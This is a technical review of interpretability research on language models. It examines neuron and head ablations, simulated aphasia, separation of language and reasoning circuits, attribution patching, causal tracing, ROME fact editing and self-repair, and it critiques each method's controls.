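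If the link is real, the neurons supply something these models need but that is not required for modeling language in general. Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with different methods of rescaling. One change reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0.

### What a random ablation rules out

A standard check on any ablation is to remove the same number of parts at random. In three of the largest models, Qin and colleagues silenced up to 1,000 random neurons, and perplexity rose only gradually. These models therefore don't collapse whenever they lose a few neurons. But the check cannot show whether the critical neurons handle language specifically or keep the whole model running, since losing either kind would do more damage than losing random neurons.

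Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, faced the same difficulty. They used the internal activity of six models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed the 1% of parameters that mattered most across all three languages. This reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60% on average.

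They compared this with removing parameters at random, to rule out that any loss of parameters would have the same effect. But removing the chosen parameters also raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to 3.8 million. A model in that state would probably predict brain activity badly whatever the removed parameters normally did. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a better control, damaging other parameters until the model predicts text equally badly. If that model predicted brain activity better, a general loss of ability could not explain the difference.

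The random control may also have disturbed the model too little. The researchers chose the important parameters partly for their size, so a random 1% would usually contain smaller ones. Choosing random parameters of similar magnitude would make the comparison fairer.

Their other ablations provide a stronger control. The researchers removed parameters that were especially important for just one language, and in Mistral-8B this harmed predictions most for native speakers of that language. Each ablation is a control for the others, because all were selected in the same way and were the same size. A general loss of competence would not explain why the most affected group changed with the language.

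### Imitating aphasia

Damage that leaves some language intact should be more informative than total collapse. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* looks for such damage in attention heads. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They added a class for "model scrambles", the kind of garbage Qin and colleagues' models produced, so the classifier would not mistake such output for aphasia.

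For each model, they ablated every head individually and ranked the heads by how much the resulting text resembled the target type of aphasia. They then ablated more and more heads together until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that didn't need to be ablated. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target. With 101 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat's version of Cinderella was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", which the classifier labelled as Broca's aphasia. The model still answered yes when asked if it knew the story, which is only weak evidence that it did.

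The researchers' further tests cast doubt on their conclusion that they isolated language functions in discrete circuits. When they gave the damaged models new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The ablations for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, three times what chance would produce. Searching through combinations of heads until one gives the desired label is like searching through patients for a striking case. The damage was real, but its resemblance to one type of aphasia was mostly confined to the answer the researchers had used in the search.

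Restoring the heads did not reveal a clean circuit either. For most heads, restoring that head alone stopped the answer from resembling the target, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction from the model's activity undid the effect almost as often as removing the direction associated with aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* therefore illustrates why a restoration experiment needs a random control too.

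Steering worked better. The researchers steered each model along the mean difference between its activity on patients' transcripts and its activity on healthy people's. Two experts judged the answers to new prompts, and the table counts an answer if either expert gave it the label.

| Steered towards | Answers | Broca-like | Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 77 | 13 | 44 |

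The pattern resembles a double dissociation, but steering removes nothing from the model. It pushes the model towards the way patients talk, and an actor can talk like a patient without having a brain injury. The result is good evidence that the models represent differences between the two kinds of speech, but not that they have separate parts whose loss would produce each kind.

### Stroke patients as an outside standard

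Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, propose judging damaged models against patients. They first used data from about 200 people with aphasia to predict the location of brain damage from the kinds of errors each person made. The predictions were modestly accurate, explaining at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region.

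Next, they added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a model with 13 billion parameters, and gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests. They entered the model's errors into the formula for patients to predict a brain lesion. They then found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and compared their average lesion with the prediction. These patients' average lesion matched the prediction better than that of randomly chosen patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions, where chance would give 50%. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

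This comparison tests the formula more than it tests the language model. The formula's only input is a list of error rates, and because the researchers fitted it to these patients, those with error rates similar to the input should tend to have the lesions it predicts. An invented list of plausible error rates might match just as well, so such lists would be a better baseline than random patients. Fridriksson and colleagues found that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, but they acknowledge that the formula may have inherited this division from the patients. Two of the researchers also have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

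The proposal cannot show what Qwen2.5-72B lost, because the researchers excluded conditions in which the model almost never responded or nearly all its errors were of one kind. For milder damage, they suggest a more demanding test that starts with each patient's errors and identifies the layers where damage best reproduces them. If patients who confuse meanings consistently matched one group of layers and patients who confuse sounds matched another, that would be evidence about how the model itself is organized.

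## Separate neurons for language and for reasoning

The clearest double dissociation in language models comes from ablations that leave most of a model's abilities intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that, in six large models, interfering with one small set of neurons made grammar worse and hardly affected reasoning, while interfering with other sets did the reverse. This is good evidence that grammar and reasoning depend on partly different neurons. But the method of choosing the neurons hides many that both abilities might need, and the study did not test factual recall.

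### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that "the keys" takes "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

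The distinction between language and reasoning comes from research on the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost almost all their language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model may need similarly specialized mechanisms to use language as people do.

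Word meanings are part of formal competence and general knowledge is part of functional competence, but meanings and knowledge are hard to separate. For example, "a rose is a flower" is both a fact about roses and part of what "rose" means.

### Ranking neurons with pairs of prompts

To find the neurons that matter for a task, researchers write minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". Researchers could use activation patching to measure how much each neuron contributes to that choice, but they would need a separate run for each neuron on every pair, and even the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million neurons.

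Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. It needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, explain. The backward pass calculates how sensitive the answer is to each internal value. Each neuron then gets a score:

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

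Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative, and $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer. The last factor is the rate at which $m$ changes with the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its score is then 0.4. A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the difference between the prompts and influences the answer.

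The estimate assumes that the effect of a change grows in a straight line, which is often wrong. If $m$ equals $z^2$ and patching raises the activity from 0 to 2, the true effect is 4. But the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main source of error is how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than the patched component itself. They correct for it with a second term:

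$$\hat\Delta = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The change in activity is $\delta$, and $H$ describes how the slope changes as the activity changes. In the example, the second term is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which removes the error. In a real network some error usually remains, so researchers still need to check the most important neurons by intervening on them.

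### Circuits that overlap little

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a divide between formal and functional mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks included giving the plural of an invented word, such as "trult", and their five functional tasks included tracking which object was in which box.

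For each task they found a circuit, a small subgraph that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task when the rest of the model is ablated. They scored the connections between the model's components with a more accurate form of attribution patching, which averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. They then kept the fewest top-scoring connections that recovered 85% of the model's performance.

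They compared these circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how well one task's circuit performs another task:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

The whole model scores $m$ on the original prompt and $m_0$ on the alternative prompt. It scores $m_C$ when only the connections in circuit $C$ work normally. The result is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does not help.

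| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap figures give little support for a single language network, because circuits for formal tasks overlap barely more with each other than with circuits for functional tasks. The overlap between the two groups doesn't arise only because the functional tasks use words, since circuits for symbolic arithmetic and for repeating random tokens also overlapped with the formal circuits, by 0.09 on average.

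Cross-task faithfulness does suggest a modest divide. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. But the circuit for one formal task typically recovers only 11% of the performance on another.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share ten, their overlap is 10/190, or about 5%. But if those ten account for half of the performance on both tasks, and the effects of connections add up, each circuit can do about half of the other's task. Conversely, two circuits that share 90 of their 100 connections have an overlap of 82%, but neither can do the other's task if the ten it lacks include an essential one. Overlap also depends on size. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average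 and the one for naming the colours of objects 3.00%, so circuits of those sizes could not overlap by more than 24% even if the larger contained the smaller.

Only one of the ten tasks directly tests recall of facts. In it, the model must complete "France, whose capital," with "Paris". The researchers also tried the reverse, in which the model names the country. The circuits for these two versions had an overlap of 0.43 and clustered apart from those for both the formal tasks and the other functional tasks. Factual recall may therefore differ from reasoning as well as from grammar.

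### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026) covers more tasks and much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks fall into four domains that correspond to different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks concern language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

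The selected sets overlapped by 12.9% on average when two tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0% when they came from different domains. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%. At an overlap of 12.9%, two sets share about 23% of their neurons, so most of the neurons selected for one grammar task, for example, were not selected for another.

Next, while a model worked on one task, the researchers set the neurons selected for a different task to the activity they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table breaks these losses down by domain.

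| Domain | Its neurons ablated: loss on its other tasks | Its neurons ablated: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The result is clearest for language. Some of the 20.4-point loss there is unsurprising, because three of the eight language tasks test the same rule, which requires "this boy" but "these boys". The social reasoning result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

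In a free-text example of this contrast, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. With the language neurons set to zero, the model still correctly answered that the heated band would pull back more weakly, but made errors in grammar and word forms. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions, for example that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. The example covers only one question and one model, and the researchers silenced 5% of the neurons rather than 0.1% so that the effects would be visible in a single answer.

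### Could shared wording explain it?

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary and format. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To test whether this explains the result, the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and cannot do most of the tasks. The model got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 25%. On the reasoning pairs, the model usually preferred the same answer for both prompts.

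GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Shared wording is therefore not enough to separate the kinds of reasoning, at least in a model this small. A large model that understood the wording but could not do the reasoning would be a fairer control. The paper calls GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but this is an exaggeration, since the standardized effect size was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models.

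In a second check, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. But this check covers only the prompts, not the answers. Some neurons may just promote certain answer words, such as numbers, so tasks with similar answers would share them.

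### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the symbols and the task separately, which helps to rule out that explanation. They found circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model calculated expressions such as 2 * 12 + 3. In another, both the expressions and the answers were in words. In a third, the model was asked to spell out the expression without calculating it.

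In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculating with numerals scored 0.53 for faithfulness on calculating with words, nearly as high as that task's own circuit (0.57). On spelling out, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.98 for that task's own circuit. How well the circuit transferred depended more on the operation the model had to perform than on the symbols it read or wrote.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely dissociated. Their main charts divide each score by the score of the target task's own circuit, but an appendix gives the undivided scores. The table shows some of these for Qwen3-8B.

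| Circuit | Arithmetic | Subject–verb agreement | "He" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

(A score above 1 means that the circuit did better than the whole model, which can happen if it leaves out parts that favour the wrong answer.)

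The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for the three language tasks, as we would expect if arithmetic and language were dissociated. But the language circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, which is 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The circuit for naming a category ("roses, and other flowers") even does better on arithmetic than on either grammar task. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scores 0.34 on arithmetic, compared with 0.58 for the arithmetic circuit.

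The dissociation is therefore lopsided, possibly because the language circuits include general-purpose connections that arithmetic also needs. Kisako and colleagues similarly suggest that overlap and faithfulness sometimes disagree because a few important connections may serve several tasks. A low overlap thus does not prove that two tasks have independent mechanisms.

They also tested an old idea that language and arithmetic share a way of handling nested structure. One task asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another asked for the main word of a phrase within a short sentence. Each circuit did poorly on the other's task, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18. However, the circuit for choosing the first calculation was also no better at arithmetic than the circuit for subject–verb agreement, although a person would need to choose the first calculation to get the answer. The models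 may do arithmetic differently from people, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about how people do it.

### Neurons that a minimal pair cannot reveal

The results from the six large models meet the crossover rule, so the loss of a single shared resource cannot explain them. Ablating language neurons makes a model worse at language but leaves its reasoning nearly normal, and ablating formal-reasoning neurons has the opposite effect. The pattern is also unlikely to be a quirk of one small network, since it appeared in all six models and each ablation affected more than a thousand neurons.

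Language and reasoning could share important neurons that the attribution score misses. The score multiplies a neuron's influence by the difference in its activity between two prompts, so a neuron that is equally active on both gets a score of zero, however much the answer depends on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the problem in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of a model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not parts that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that encode that the answer should be a country.

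A good minimal pair makes this blind spot larger because it changes only one detail. Two addition problems usually have the same grammar. Neurons that process this grammar may be equally active on both and so score zero for addition, even if the model could not understand the question without them. The three neurons that Qin and colleagues silenced to make Qwen2.5-72B produce gibberish could be missing from every task's set for the same reason. The researchers also calculated their scores only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss neurons that act on earlier words.

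A neuron that carried the deciding detail in both grammar and arithmetic tasks would still change its activity within the pairs and could score highly for both. The overlap between domains is only 3.0%, which suggests that such neurons are uncommon among those with the highest scores.

The main ablation has the same limitation as the scores. If a language neuron is equally active on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", replacing its activity on the first with its activity on the second changes nothing. The model's accuracy at addition therefore cannot fall, even if addition depends on that neuron.

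The researchers repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with two other methods. One replaced each neuron's activity with zero, and the other replaced it with the neuron's average activity over a body of text. These methods can show that a task depends on a neuron even if the neuron's activity is the same for both prompts. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Replacement | Language neurons: language tasks | Language neurons: other tasks | Formal-reasoning neurons: formal tasks | Formal-reasoning neurons: other tasks |
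|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on the alternative prompt | 19.6 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Average activity | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

These controls answer half of the objection. Silencing the language neurons lowered performance on other tasks by only 0.7 points on average, so reasoning in this model barely depended on those particular neurons, and the double dissociation still holds. But the researchers silenced only the neurons that attribution patching had selected. Any neurons that the minimal pairs missed stayed active in all three versions of the experiment, so the controls could not reveal them.

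To answer the other half, researchers would have to select neurons again. They could recalculate the scores at every token, rather than only the last, using each neuron's average activity in place of $z_i'$. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts could then still score highly if its activity differed from its average. If many of the top neurons for grammar and arithmetic were the same, the separation would apply mainly to the details that decide between two answers. Comparing with the average would still miss the importance of neurons that are constantly active in all text, so researchers would have to compare their activity with zero.

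The largest losses in the table came partly from the alternative prompt's activity, which favours the wrong answer. When the researchers silenced the same neurons instead, accuracy on tasks in the same domain fell by only 6 to 9 points, so the model could still do most of these tasks without them. Other parts of the model may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when another component fails, and mention a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

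Brain scans can miss necessary regions in a similar way. Researchers often locate the language network by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. Hanna and colleagues point out that visual areas essential for reading respond to both, so the comparison misses them. But the case for a separate language network in the brain also rests on people with severe aphasia who can still reason, and the locations of their injuries were not chosen using minimal pairs.

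### The choice of the top 0.1%

The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons the researchers select. The table gives the average overlap across all six models and the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B, where the ablation again used activity from the alternative prompt.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
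|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At 0.05%, the overlap is about five times as high within domains as across them, but at 5% it is only 1.4 times as high. The researchers note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5% would overlap by only 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2% between domains. More convincingly, they also suggest that the most specialized neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking and that wider selections add neurons that many tasks share.

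The dissociation remained statistically significant at every threshold, so it did not depend on the choice of 0.1%. But the domains looked more separate at 0.1% than in larger sets of neurons, which matter more to performance. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little sign of a separate language network when they measured overlap. Their circuits had to recover 85% of a model's performance, so they had to include less specialized parts. The comparison is rough because most of their circuits consisted of connections rather than neurons.

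### From grammar and reasoning to fluency and factuality

None of the four domains is factual recall, so the 46 tasks do not directly test whether fluency and factuality depend on different neurons. The language tasks are also a narrow test of fluency, because in most of them the model only chooses between two forms, such as "himself" and "herself", which is much easier than writing a well-formed paragraph.

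Some of the tasks do depend on facts, but in a way that blurs the comparison. To predict that an iron chain will sink, a model has to know something about iron. If it answers incorrectly after an ablation, it may have lost that knowledge or the ability to reason with it, and its accuracy score does not distinguish the two. One of the language tasks also requires the model to know that sapphires are gems.

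The rubber-band answers come closest to a double dissociation between fluency and factuality. One ablation produced an ungrammatical but true answer, and the other produced a fluent but false one. The damage to grammar was mild enough that the ungrammatical answer could still be read and checked, unlike the output of the models that Qin and colleagues damaged. To establish the pattern, researchers would need to ask many factual questions and have people who don't know which neurons were silenced score grammar and truth separately.

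Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did interfere with factual recall. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 2B, then grouped features in neighbouring layers that were active on the same words. One group corresponded to China. When they ablated it and asked for the capital of China, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97%, and "Madrid" became the most likely answer at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". The model got the fact wrong but still answered with a capital city. When they instead ablated a separate group that corresponded to the idea of a capital, the model gave more weight to words such as "China" and "the".

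This neatly separates two ingredients of a factual answer, but it has a limitation much like that of minimal pairs. Deng and colleagues first discarded every feature active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text, which would exclude most of what the model uses all the time. They also looked mainly at the next few words rather than longer passages, so the experiment is only a limited test of fluency. Ablating the China features may simply have hidden which country the question was about, so the wrong answer does not show where the model stores the fact that Beijing is the capital.

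## The search for where a model stores its facts

The best-known method for finding where a model stores a fact is causal tracing, in which researchers disrupt a model's input and look for the internal activity that restores the right answer. It has pointed to similar places in several models, and researchers have edited facts there. But edits also work in places where tracing finds little. Researchers can also wrongly dismiss a part as irrelevant because ablating it has no effect.

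### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model read the prompt normally and predicted "Seattle". The researchers saved all its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". The model lost track of what the sentence was about and usually gave a wrong answer.
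3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back the saved activity at one layer and one token, and let the model continue from there.

They repeated the last run for every layer and token. The effect of each restoration is:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activity just before the answer also helped, which was unsurprising because the model has nearly finished its prediction by then.

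The activity at layer 15 includes everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which parts of the model were responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore separately restored the outputs of attention and of the blocks of neurons called MLPs. Restoring one layer's output has little effect, so they restored several neighbouring layers together. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

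They also restored an early layer while holding the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. The restoration then had no effect, so the early signal had to pass through the middle MLPs to have one. They therefore proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

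### Editing a fact

To test this proposal, Meng and colleagues changed individual facts by editing a single MLP. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of the MLP as a lookup table. Given a key $k_*$, the neurons' activity at the end of "Space Needle", the matrix returns a value that helps the model produce "Seattle". The researchers searched for a different value, $v_*$, that made the model answer "Paris", and then changed the matrix so that it would return this value:

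$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, helps limit how much the edit disturbs other facts. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix, any key at right angles to $k_*$ returns the same value as before.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits generalized best to new wordings around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues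 took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Edits that ignore the map

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers tracing identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. Editors usually changed layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

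Edits to layer 6 worked even for those facts. At that layer, a fact with a larger tracing effect was actually slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no correlation. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the success of edits they could explain:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
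| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this is a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But the result held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to new wordings. It also held for other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

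Tracing helped little even with an edit designed to resemble it as closely as possible. Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the true answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing then explained an extra 3% of the variation in editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

### Why both results can be right

The residual stream offers a simple explanation, because each layer adds to it. Suppose the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris" is the sum of what the layers contribute:

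$$m = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{28}$$

If layer 6 contributes 3 and the other layers together contribute 1, then $m = 4$ and the model answers "Seattle". Tracing would correctly point to layer 6. But an editor could make layer 17 contribute an extra −6, which would lower $m$ to −2 and change the answer to "Paris", even though layer 6 would still contribute 3. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

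A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, not that it held the answer before. This weakens ROME as evidence for where facts are stored, but it does not refute the tracing results. Tracing measures which activity in the unedited model carries information about the answer, and Hase and colleagues defend it as a reasonable way to measure this. Tracing also helped with choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

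More recent results partly support the original localization. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models that fill in masked words rather than writing strictly from left to right. In all four, the right answer depended on MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Ablating MLPs and estimating their effects from gradients gave similar locations.

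The exact layer is less dependable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, and the peak of a broad curve can move easily. Still, rephrasing a question should not change where a fact is stored, so the peak probably reflects how the model processes a particular prompt as well as what it has stored.

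Models can also differ in which kind of component matters most for recalling facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, as before, but in models based on Qwen, restoring early attention had the larger effect. Yet little changed in the Qwen-based models when the researchers cut early attention out of the restored signal's path. They concluded that the cut had not fully suppressed attention, and a stronger intervention, which set attention's output to zero in five layers at once, did reduce recall. Another possible explanation for the first cut's small effect is that other parts of the model compensated for it.

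### When an ablation seems to do nothing

Compensation of this kind, called self-repair, is common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 facts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with the total effect, which is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it react.

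For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution. We would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

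Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define self-repair as:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

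Some of this repair comes from later neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and this causes later neurons to subtract 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Another part of the repair, perhaps 30% by Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, comes from the rescaling that a model applies before its final step. Suppose the final vector has a component of 5 towards the right answer and 3 in an unrelated direction, and one head supplied 1 of the 5. The model divides the vector by its length:

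| | Component towards the answer after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Before ablation | $5/\sqrt{34} = 0.86$ |
| After ablation, if the divisor stayed the same | $4/\sqrt{34} = 0.69$ |
| After ablation, with the new length | $4/5 = 0.80$ |

Removing the head shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. In this example, this growth hides two-thirds of the loss.

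Self-repair also varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head, and it sometimes overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to their results.

In many current models, cancellation is part of normal processing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. If the contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They did not find the pattern in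 GPT-2 models, so results about facts in GPT-2 may not fully apply to newer models.

### Why self-repair breaks the subtraction assumption

Self-repair violates Caramazza's assumption that damage only subtracts, because the remaining parts change what they contribute even though their weights stay the same. Someone who made that assumption would credit the head in the example above with 0.2 instead of 0.5, and would conclude that the head did nothing if the repair were complete.

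Self-repair can also create a false dissociation. Suppose a head contributes equally to grammar and factual recall, but later layers can compensate for its loss only in grammar. Ablating the head would impair recall and spare grammar, so the head would appear to be specialized for factual recall. The difference would come from the repair, just as it came from the workarounds in Chater's example of writing and picking fruit.

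Ablation is still useful because repair is usually incomplete, so a very important part should still stand out, as Rushing and Nanda point out. They worry more about borderline parts, which an ablation may wrongly include in a circuit or leave out. Measuring a part's direct effect as well would reveal some hidden contributions, and ablating the part together with its likely backups would reveal others. Rushing and Nanda also recommend holding the rescaling fixed, or not replacing with zeros, since zeros change the vector's length most.

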